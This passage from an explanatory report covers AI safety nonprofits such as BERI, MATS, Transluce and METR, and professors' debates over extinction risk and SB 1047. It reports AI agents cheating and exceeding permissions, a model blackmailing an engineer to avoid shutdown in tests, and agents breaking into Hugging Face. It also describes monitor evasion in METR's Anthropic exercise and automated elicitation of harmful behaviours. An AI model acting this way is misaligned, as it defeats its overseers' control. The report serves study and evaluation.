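
A professor with money for an engineer or an assistant may still have to wait while the university approves the job, advertises it and fits it into a pay scale. BERI is a separate charity, so it can hire the person itself and place them in the research group. It can also buy equipment or pay interns for the group.

CHAI lists J.P. Gonzales as Russell's executive assistant, working at the center but employed by BERI. He handles travel, events and publicity, which leaves Russell more time for research and advocacy. Open Philanthropy funded engineers, interns' stipends and a computing cluster for CHAI through BERI.

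Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, and more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another project that Critch supports.

BERI started at Berkeley but has since spread to many other universities. It reported that by early 2023 it had given more than $6 million of administrative and operational help to projects at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. A year later it was working with 37 university groups. BERI described its main job as helping with tasks that are "difficult or impossible to accomplish through existing university administration channels." Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant to help it take on more groups in 2024.

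In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people at the 14 groups it then worked with, and 28 replied. They estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of the researchers' own time.

The survey is fairly good evidence that university administration was a real obstacle, but it probably exaggerates how much BERI achieved. More than half the people surveyed did not reply, and most of those surveyed had recently received help from BERI. That help was free, and they presumably wanted to keep it.

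As an outside employer, BERI doesn't have to follow university rules on job advertising and fixed pay scales, which exist partly to prevent favoritism. Its employees may also have less job protection than university employees doing similar work.

### How MATS left Stanford

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 as a two-month SERI program in which students did alignment research under a mentor. Open Philanthropy's grants show roughly when it stopped being a Stanford program:

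| Date of grant | Amount | Cohort | BERI's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | First | SERI |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | Second | SERI |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | Third | SERI |
| June 2023 | $428,942 | Fourth | SERI |
| After June 2023 | $2,641,368 | Later | AI Safety Support |

Open Philanthropy also funded the fourth cohort through a separate grant to AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, which is the only reason the cohort looks inexpensive. Open Philanthropy no longer mentioned Stanford when it made the next grant.

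MATS began moving toward Berkeley before its name changed. As early as the second cohort, it aimed to connect participants with "the Berkeley alignment research community," according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. BERI also received the grants for all four SERI cohorts, so Stanford did not have to administer them.

It is unclear why MATS dropped Stanford's name. The most likely explanation is that it no longer needed the university, since its money came through BERI and many possible mentors worked in or near Berkeley. Its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, was not a Stanford student. He earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland in Australia and did independent alignment research for SERI, according to MATS.

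The program has grown a great deal since then, and in 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows in the winter 2027 cohort will get $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and those on technical projects will also get up to $16,000 a month for computing. Over the cohort's 12 weeks, one fellow could spend more than $40,000 on computing, about what Song's group spent on access to companies' models for the first CyberGym paper.

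MATS had trained 446 fellows by 2026. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded startups in the field, including Apollo Research.

An earlier survey shows how uncertain such percentages can be. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni of the first four cohorts replied, 46% of the total, and that 78% of them were working on alignment. That is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni, so the true share was between 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. It was probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it.

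The 78% also includes people in different situations. According to MATS, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment or the related field of AI control, while 29% were doing independent research. Independent research can be valuable, but it can also be a stopgap during a job search.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that alumni mostly credit MATS with giving them professional connections and a stronger résumé, and mention new skills less often. The analysis warns of the same bias in who replies. The alumni's answers suggest that MATS works largely by selecting able people and introducing them to employers, which would still be useful if employers couldn't otherwise tell which newcomers were good.

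### Transluce and the search for rare behavior

Steinhardt kept his Berkeley professorship when he and Schwettmann founded Transluce in October 2024. Schwettmann came from MIT, where she had studied what happens inside neural networks, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*.

Transluce uses AI models to study other AI models. One of its main tools is the investigator agent, a language model that learns to write prompts that bring out a particular behavior in another model. Suppose researchers want to know when a chatbot will claim to have a human body:

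1. The investigator writes a prompt.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. A third model, the judge, decides whether the reply claims a human body.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the investigator for prompts that worked, and it tries again.

This stops working when the behavior is rare. If a prompt produces the claim once in 1,000 replies, an investigator who tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing the claim. A prompt that produces it once in 10,000 replies would usually give the same result, so the investigator can't tell which prompt is more promising.

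In a talk titled *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann described a method Transluce calls the propensity bound, which gets around this problem. Another model, the proposal model, writes replies that show the behavior. The researchers then calculate how likely the chatbot would have been to write those replies itself.

Let p(y | x) be the chatbot's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and let q(y | x) be the proposal model's. If the proposal model only writes replies that show the behavior, the chatbot's total probability P(x) of showing it satisfies

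log P(x) ≥ the average of [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)] over replies y from the proposal model.

For example, suppose the chatbot claims to have a human body in only two possible replies, which it gives with probabilities 0.0008 and 0.0002. The true value of P(x) is then 0.001. If the proposal model writes each reply half the time, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.0008. If it writes the first reply four times as often as the second, as the chatbot does, the bound is exactly 0.001. Either way, the investigator gets a useful score for a prompt that would probably have scored zero in 100 ordinary trials.

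The calculation requires the chatbot's probabilities for whole replies. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but companies usually don't reveal them for closed ones.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) presents a public catalog of strange behavior in six open models, built using automated searches. One search method used a model's internals to evolve prompts toward a chosen behavior, and the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts. Cassidy Laidlaw is the CHAI student who led the work on AssistanceZero.

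They found more than 1,300 patterns of behavior and published over 175,000 transcripts. Some patterns appeared in 1% of a model's replies to the relevant prompts, and others appeared consistently. Many were harmless, such as a DeepSeek model answering in Russian when asked about a moral dilemma in English. Others were dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm.

Much of the work went into the judge. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as a recommendation of self-harm, and an automated search will quickly exploit a mistake like that. So people labeled transcripts by hand, and a language model revised the judge's list of yes-or-no questions until the judge's answers consistently matched the human labels.

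WeirdChat is strong evidence that these behaviors exist, since anyone can read the transcripts and try the prompts. But it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them, because the team was looking for failures. The judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models studied, so it graded its own replies.

In August 2026, Transluce published a study of chatbots and mental health that was closer to ordinary use. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behavior. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic.

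The study covered 77 versions of AI models. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats, while current chatbots almost never explicitly encouraged suicide. But most models were still too willing to help with requests such as a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious. They often recommended getting support in the same reply, so a test that only checked for a hotline number would have missed the problem.

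### Why they worked outside the university

Steinhardt is the only one of these founders known to have held a professorship at the time, and he kept it. Hendrycks and Gleave were at or near the end of their doctorates, when students normally move on, for example to a company or another university. Christiano left OpenAI to found ARC. The seven organizations were therefore not all founded by professors who had given up on universities.

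In Transluce's founding letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann mainly describe the open, scalable tools they want to build for understanding AI systems. They also argue that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the safety of their own products, and that the public should be able to scrutinize the tools used to check models. These arguments explain why they didn't build Transluce inside a company, but not why they didn't build it as a Berkeley laboratory, which could also have published its tools and criticized the industry.

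Transluce planned to spend 60% of its funding on expanding its research, including hiring engineers, creating an infrastructure team and increasing its computing budget tenfold. A university group would find this hard because it consists mainly of doctoral students. Each needs their own thesis, so ten of them can't easily spend two years building one shared piece of software.

Pay is another reason. Transluce claims it regularly competes with the top AI companies for staff and wins. A professor who wanted to make similar offers would have to work around the university's pay scales. BERI can do this for an assistant or a few engineers, but Transluce wanted a whole laboratory of engineers.

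Universities usually add an overhead charge to research grants for buildings and administration. If the charge were 50% of direct costs, a $300,000 grant would pay for $200,000 of research. Private donors often negotiate a lower rate, and a nonprofit has to pay its own rent and lawyers, so it may save less than this example suggests. Transluce expected to spend 5% of its new money on such costs.

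It is harder to tell how much the pressure to publish mattered. Students and young professors need papers for their careers, but some of the most useful safety work produces few. More than 25 organizations, including Anthropic, METR and laboratories at Princeton and the University of Illinois, have used Docent, Transluce's program that helps people analyze long records of what AI agents did. Such a program needs constant maintenance, and a student would get little academic credit for fixing its bugs.

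When the nonprofit Transluce set its $11 million target, about 20% of its funding was earned revenue, which it hoped to turn into a sustainable business. If much of that revenue came from the AI companies it tests, Transluce would risk the conflict of interest its founders had warned about. Transluce says it seeks donations partly to reduce this risk.

### What companies let METR see

In 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. It also received confidential information, including how the companies themselves used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

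METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. The evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that companies had reported privately.

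METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Agents often cheated or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which one had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

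One METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they need to reason in writing about difficult tasks and the monitors can read that reasoning.

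No one could have reached these conclusions without this access. The companies' released models may be weaker than their internal ones, and outsiders cannot test monitoring systems that are used only internally. METR also argues that checking a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing each model at release, since a model can do damage inside a company before it is released.

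Companies still decide what an evaluator can see. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A small nonprofit can't count on checking the final version before release when a government body couldn't.

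### Did the nonprofits drain the universities?

Critics can fairly say that these organizations take people universities need. METR reports that it has hired excellent researchers from top doctoral programs. A researcher who joins METR instead of becoming a professor will probably never supervise a doctoral student, and Steinhardt has to divide his time between his students and a job as demanding as running a company.

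How much universities lose when nonprofits hire these people depends on where they would otherwise have gone. Universities have few openings, and six of the 16 former CHAI students went to company labs. A nonprofit that hires someone who would have joined OpenAI doesn't take them from a university, and may have kept their research public. The loss is more serious for the few people who could have become professors and trained students.

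The nonprofits also support university research. BERI provides staff, stipends and equipment, and has done so for both Stanford and Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* records $333,000 for BERI's work with SERI in 2021, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2026) lists another $400,000 for summer fellowships in June 2022. CAIS researchers worked with Carnegie Mellon University on a way to generate jailbreaks automatically. Steinhardt mentors MATS fellows, and at least one MATS alumnus continued research from the program in graduate school at Oxford.

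Transluce has also written papers with Stanford researchers. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) developed the approach behind Transluce's investigators. Its co-authors include Steinhardt, Schwettmann, and Stanford's Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto.

That paper appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2025, and the first FAR.AI paper on beating Go programs appeared there in 2023. This also answers part of the complaint that nonprofits escape peer review. MATS reports that 75% of the scholars in a 2024 extension program published something, and that a conference accepted the work of 57% of those. That is about 43% of all the scholars, a respectable share for people new to research. The rest of the published output includes forum posts and code that may have had no formal review.

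The complaint is more serious for reports that nonprofits publish themselves, such as *WeirdChat* and METR's assessment of the four companies. These can influence companies and governments before any outside expert has checked the methods. The usual defense is that a six-month review is of little use when models change every few months. This is a good reason to publish first, but the authors can still invite review afterward.

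*WeirdChat* also makes its data public, so critics can look for mistakes themselves. METR's report is harder to check because it relies partly on confidential information, which academic reviewers couldn't see either. A second evaluator with the same access would be a better check than an ordinary journal. Transluce has helped set up a forum of evaluators, which has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum access, transparency and independence an outside assessment should have.

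## Professors who endorse or dispute the risk of extinction

Besides supplying people and papers, a university can lend its professors' reputations to an idea. When a company warns that AI could kill everyone, listeners may suspect it of advertising, and a nonprofit that gives the same warning may depend on donors who already believe it. Tenured professors seem more credible because they have studied the subject for years, can hold unpopular opinions without losing their jobs, and often own no stock whose value depends on whether the warning is true.

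Professors who know how to build learning programs aren't necessarily good at predicting what such programs will do to the world in twenty years. University researchers also see less of the most advanced models than AI companies do. Stuart Russell acknowledged at a conference in November 2026 that the heads of AI companies see more of the latest models than he does and that, as an outsider, he didn't know where the leading edge was, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*.

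Even tenured professors depend on outside funders to pay their students. CHAI has relied heavily on donors who take the risk of extinction seriously, and a director who decided the risk was small would probably find it harder to get the next grant. Some professors who dispute the risk have financial interests too. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who thinks talk of extinction is exaggerated, founded World Labs in 2024. According to *From ImageNet to Spatial AI* (2026), she announced in September 2026 that the company would join AMD, where she became executive vice president and chief scientist. AMD sells chips to AI companies, so rules that slowed AI down could hurt its business.

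### Russell's path from the textbook to the Reith Lectures

Russell owes much of his authority to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used it. Critics who dispute his predictions can't easily claim that he doesn't understand AI.

Russell now thinks the book's first edition, from 1994, missed something important when it organized the field around an agent that maximizes some measure of performance, such as finding the shortest route, winning a game or picking up a cup. He calls this the standard model. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, he says it fails in the real world because nobody can put everything that matters into one measure. The first edition even had examples of this problem with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. In a well-known version, a robot that earns points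 for the dirt it picks up can dump the dirt out and pick it up again.

Russell also told the interviewer that no teacher mentioned ethics in any course during his doctorate. He said computer scientists probably thought they worked only in a digital world, where a picture on a screen can't kill anyone. His criticism is more credible because he is criticizing his own best-known work.

Russell was writing publicly about superintelligent machines by 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy paid to launch CHAI, so the donors didn't buy his opinion. Their money did give him staff and time to spread it, which partly explains his fame.

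*Human Compatible* (2019) brought CHAI's research to general readers and replied to skeptics, including Andrew Ng, Russell's co-author on inverse reinforcement learning. Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that the AI industry was more like a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's analogy is fair only if companies are trying to build machines that surpass people, which was arguable in 2019 but is now the openly stated goal of several companies.

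In *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell uses "value" in the economist's sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is to someone, "from pizza to paradise." He partly blames the word for some readers' belief that he wanted to install his own moral views in every machine. His definition answers that charge, but it doesn't explain how a machine should weigh people's conflicting preferences.

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes Russell as "a ubiquitous figure" at international meetings on AI risk. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual series on British radio. Two of his four lectures were about weapons and jobs rather than extinction.

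### Whether to slow down, and whether alignment is possible

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace its progress. Russell told NDTV that this was like driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted no system released until its developer had shown that it had the necessary safety properties, a requirement that already applies to aircraft and medicines.

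Russell was less hostile to Anthropic's proposal than InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) suggests. The article presents him as a critic of the proposal who wants compulsory state certification instead. He told NDTV that Amodei also recognized the need for preconditions in his essay, and Russell was pleased that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with it.

Nobody knows how to pass Russell's test. In Sinha's February 2026 interview, *'AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct'*, Russell said that a moratorium could be very short, since a company that developed safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people in every area, tomorrow would be free to use it. But he also said that because no one understands how current systems work, researchers could prove only that they are unsafe. A strict requirement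 would then amount to a ban on the most powerful systems for as long as companies keep building them the way they do now.

Russell accepts this, but he argues that companies' inability to comply is no reason to deny everyone else protection. He suggests starting with plainly unacceptable behavior, such as uncontrolled self-copying, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. This is more practical than a general proof of safety because testers can look for each of these, although passing such tests wouldn't prove that the behavior will never occur.

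In early October 2026, after OpenAI had scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell discussed alignment in an interview in The Information headlined *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. His claim was narrower than the headline may suggest. According to InternetUA, he said it is impossible to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what they want. He also said he regrets introducing the term for this in 2014, because people now think perfect alignment is the only solution.

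That is consistent with CHAI's work on assistance games. Russell still thinks safe AI is possible, but not by writing down the right goal, an approach he never favored. He is much more pessimistic about current methods. Mint (2026) quotes him as calling the technology of training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe," meaning that no later repair will fix it. Many engineers at the labs work on such repairs and would dispute this.

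### Where Russell's warnings outrun the evidence

Russell is an expert on how machines reason and make decisions, but he often speaks about other subjects. At the same February event, he compared AI with European nuclear plants, which, according to Mint, must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said that engineers at leading labs had told him the risk of extinction was 60 or 70%, and that the industry was therefore off by a factor of "10 to 50 million." That factor is too large, because a 65% risk is 6.5 million times one in 10 million, and even certain extinction would be only 10 million times as likely. He was also comparing a yearly risk with a total one. The gap would still be huge if the engineers were right, but he didn't name them, and outsiders can't examine how they reached their numbers.

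Some of what Russell reports comes from similar private conversations. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman recounts Russell's story of a chief executive who expects governments to act only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster and considers that the best case. A senior professor hears things that ordinary researchers don't, which is a reason to listen to him, but the public has to take the story on trust.

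In several interviews Russell has said that AI systems have a strong instinct for self-preservation. He cites tests in which a model read an engineer's email, learned that he was doing something wrong and blackmailed him to avoid being switched off. The tests show that models can behave this way in situations that researchers designed to tempt them, but they do not show that models have an instinct to do so. METR studied four companies and found no extreme attempts to gain long-term power outside such tests.

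Russell's wilder scenarios probably put off some listeners. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he speculates that machines with a better knowledge of physics might turn off the sun for a few days or remove the oxygen from the air. He argues that people can't foresee the methods of something much more intelligent, just as chimpanzees couldn't foresee nuclear weapons. In the same interview, he also describes a slower danger that needs no new physics, in which people hand over more and more work to machines and gradually lose the ability to do it themselves.

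His view of the technology is also unclear. In February 2026 he said he had "never really bought into this scaling argument," the idea that more data and computing power will lead to human-level intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* reports that he expected the investment bubble to burst unless there were major breakthroughs. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports that in November he predicted AGI within one to four years. Mint may have mistaken company leaders' estimate for his, since the Hindustan Times' report of the same talk attributes a range of 2027 to 2030 to them, which is also one to four years from 2026. But he had clearly become more impressed by the technology, since he told the audience about an OpenAI system that had solved about 400 important mathematical problems in a few days.

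### What the signatures show

Professors have also endorsed the risk together, in open letters and joint papers. Four prominent documents ask for quite different things:

| Document | What signers or authors supported | Names from the two universities include |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Russell |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Russell, Dawn Song; Martin Hellman of Stanford |
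| "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress," *Science*, 2024 | A full article on the risks and on how governments and companies should respond | Russell, Song |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | Russell |

These examples don't show whether professors at Berkeley or Stanford were more likely to sign. A fair comparison would count only signatories who were professors at the time, in a department that works on AI, and divide by the number of professors who could have signed. Berkeley's computer science division has more than 50 professors, so three signatures would be about 6%.

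The rule for counting professors affects the total. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Song, a current Berkeley professor, near the top. It also lists Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford who helped invent the cryptography that protects internet traffic. A count of active AI faculty would exclude him, although he is one of the most distinguished people on the list. Adding up the names on all four documents would count Russell four times.

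The one-sentence CAIS statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and over 100 professors of AI had signed it by the time it appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organizers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the names are probably genuine. It is less clear what the signers meant, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, later said he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction."

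A short statement gets more signatures because it leaves out everything people might disagree about. Coauthoring a paper takes more commitment. There are far fewer *Science* authors than signatories, but they endorsed specific proposals, which is better evidence of what they believe.

Professors' testimony about the risk also matters less than it did in 2023. Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 researchers at frontier companies had signed a letter with a similar warning. These researchers have seen the newest models. Russell also responded to the charge that such warnings are meant to raise share prices. He said that Altman was already talking about extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to invest in, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. This is good evidence that the idea didn't begin as marketing, though some people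 may use it that way now.

### Ng, Li, Manning and Jordan

Andrew Ng is the most outspoken skeptic with ties to both universities. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Michael Jordan, became a professor at Stanford and helped start Google Brain. He later moved into business and kept an adjunct post at Stanford, so he has a commercial interest in AI and isn't a tenured professor.

In December 2023, Andrew Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Constantin (2026) finds in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that his position had barely changed by September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

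Ng's first argument is about companies' motives. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he says that frightening claims bring companies publicity, convince investors that their technology must be powerful, and can help persuade governments to restrict competing free models. Companies could benefit in these ways even if the danger is real. These motives also don't explain the position of Russell, who has no model to sell. Ng regards the wave of resignations and warnings in September 2026 as a campaign, but Constantin's outlet looked into it and found people imitating one another but no coordination.

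Russell and Ng disagree about open models. Russell told ERR Novaator that within about a year, open models could become so capable that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. He wants chipmakers to build locks into the hardware because nobody can stop software from spreading. Ng thinks proposals like this would protect the companies that have already spent billions.

Ng's second argument is better. He calls the Hugging Face attack a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and compares AI to aviation. Engineers never controlled aircraft perfectly, but they kept finding and fixing faults until flying became very safe. He thinks AI is partway through the same process.

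Russell uses aircraft to argue for the opposite policy, since no airline may carry passengers in a plane that hasn't passed its tests. Both are right about aviation, where engineers learned a great deal from crashes and regulators turned those lessons into requirements. The two men disagree about whether people will survive the first serious AI failure and be able to learn from it. Russell thinks they might not. An AI system that expected governments to shut it down after a limited disaster would have a reason to wait until it could cause an irreversible one. Ng rejects the idea of AI with a will of its own and compares it to a hammer, which nobody blames when someone uses it to dent a wall.

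Comparing AI to a hammer makes sense for legal responsibility, since a company shouldn't escape blame by saying that its AI went rogue. Russell would presumably agree. But the comparison is a poor way to predict what AI will do, because OpenAI's agents looked for a way around a barrier that the company had put up, and a hammer doesn't do that.

Ng's estimate of one in 10 million also requires extraordinary confidence. If he allowed a 1% chance that he has misunderstood the problem, and a 10% risk of extinction in that case, the overall risk would be at least one in 1,000, or 10,000 times his figure. Few people should be so certain of their argument about a technology that has surprised most experts.

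Li mostly objects to how people talk about AI. In a lecture at Stanford in late 2025, she called herself the most boring speaker on AI because exaggeration on both sides, from total extinction to endless productivity, disappointed her. According to Sofokleous10's *«Ημέρα της κρίσης» ή «απόλυτη ουτοπία»* (2025), she thinks such rhetoric misinforms people, especially those outside Silicon Valley, who need facts. Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* had reported a similar view when she was advising the Biden administration. She is surely right that the public gets a poor education in AI. But a moderate tone is not an estimate of the risk of extinction, and a 2% risk would be alarming however calmly someone described it.

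Christopher Manning, a leading Stanford researcher on language, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that the safety camp built hype with existential risks while developing AI at full speed. He criticized AI ethics researchers almost as harshly, saying they saw dangers everywhere. He thought most people in the field were in a quiet middle that expected careful engineering and regulation to keep the harms small, as happened with electricity and cars. That comparison has the same weakness as Ng's comparison to aircraft, because no car failure could have stopped the car industry from improving afterward.

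Jordan, for many years one of Berkeley's most influential machine learning professors, objects to the goal of imitating human intelligence. His 2018 essay "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" describes a prenatal scan that showed white spots, a sign of Down syndrome. He found that the statistics behind the warning came from an older, lower-resolution machine, and that the spots on the new one were probably noise. Doctors were presumably offering a risky test to many other parents for the same bad reason. Jordan argues that society already depends on large systems of data and decisions that nobody has engineered properly, and that dreams and fears about humanlike machines distract from this problem.

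His example is persuasive about medical statistics, but as an argument against the risk of extinction it is weaker than it was in 2018, when machines that could plan and write software were still far off. Evidently, Li held her views through 2025 and Ng held his through 2026. It is unclear whether Li, Manning or Jordan has reconsidered since the incidents of summer 2026.

### Does a professor's endorsement persuade anyone?

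Russell told Sinha that the most effective strategy was probably to activate public opinion. There is little direct evidence on how much his name influences that opinion. Nobody seems to have published a prominent experiment that shows people the same warning about extinction from AI with and without a professor's signature.

Vael Gates, who had finished a Berkeley doctorate and moved to Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, most of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the main arguments for AI risk and recorded the researchers' objections. They were fairly evenly split on whether the argument about alignment was valid. Some, like Ng, expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work. When Gates contacted the researchers months later, about half said the conversation had had a lasting effect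 on their beliefs, but far fewer had done anything different at work. This suggests that an hour of discussion can change experts' beliefs, although people may exaggerate the effect when their interviewer asks about it.

Gates and Collin Burns, then a Berkeley student, followed this with "What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?" (2022), for which 28 researchers read and rated short introductions to the subject. They rated a piece by Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley highest, followed by pieces by Gates and Sam Bowman, then ones by John Schulman and Russell. Two pieces by writers at Open Philanthropy, which were more philosophical, rated lowest. The researchers liked technical material by people in their own field, which supports the idea that professors make good messengers. But the pieces differed in content as well as authorship, and Russell, the most famous of the writers,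 didn't come first.

Larger surveys show no sign that the open letters changed experts' minds. In 2022, before the pause letter and the CAIS statement, the research group AI Impacts asked 738 machine learning authors how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%, and it was again 5% when the group surveyed 2,778 authors in autumn 2023. Only about 15% of those invited replied in 2023, and a median can hide changes at either extreme. Still, the median should have risen if hundreds of prominent signatures had convinced many doubters. Even before the letters, it was about 500,000 times Ng's estimate, though the survey's question was broader than his.

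Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two broad camps, which see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Ng's hammer analogy fits the first camp, and Russell's warnings fit the second. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many AI researchers therefore apparently share the concern without having heard one of the main arguments for it. They may be relying partly on their colleagues' authority, or on their own reasons.

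The best experiments on the general public test how people respond to warnings about extinction, rather than how much it matters who gives them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found, in a 2025 paper based on 10,800 participants, that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the claim, made by Manning and others, that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. It doesn't rule out an effect on which research governments and donors fund.

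### How independent are the experts from one another?

In "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues question whether people who sign the same statement reached their conclusions independently, an assumption that partly explains why a long list of signatures is impressive. They studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. People recruited through the forums write the research and forecasts discussed there, often with money from the same few donors. Members later take jobs in companies, universities and government, where their shared views can look like agreement among separate institutions.

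Paul Edwards at Stanford has complained about an alternate universe without academic review, and much of his complaint fits the Bay Area. The same funder supported CHAI, the student groups and MATS. If ten people sign a letter because the same forum convinced them, their signatures are much weaker evidence than ten independent judgments.

The criticism is weaker against the senior professors. Russell's warnings predate CHAI, and Song had a long career in computer security before she signed. A shared origin also doesn't make an idea false, since most scientific fields began with a small group who read one another's work and trained one another's students. The skeptics aren't fully independent of one another either. Jordan supervised Ng's doctorate, and Ng, Li and Manning all worked in the same Stanford department.

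## Berkeley and Stanford academics in the dispute over SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models. It addressed dangers Russell had been warning about, and professors at both universities publicly took sides. In late August the Assembly passed it 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the wiki entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

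LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amendments on August 19 and 22, after the best-known articles and letters for and against the bill had appeared. Some of their arguments therefore concern provisions that the legislature changed before it voted.

### What the final bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

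Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone could download from July 2024, fell below both limits. Meta reported that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 31 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which comes to about $77 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was well above both limits. Epoch AI estimates that its training took around 4 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $800 million at the same price per operation.

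The developer of a covered model had duties at each stage:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for dangers. It had to publish the protocol but could black out trade secrets.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help cause a "critical harm," and take reasonable care to prevent this. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
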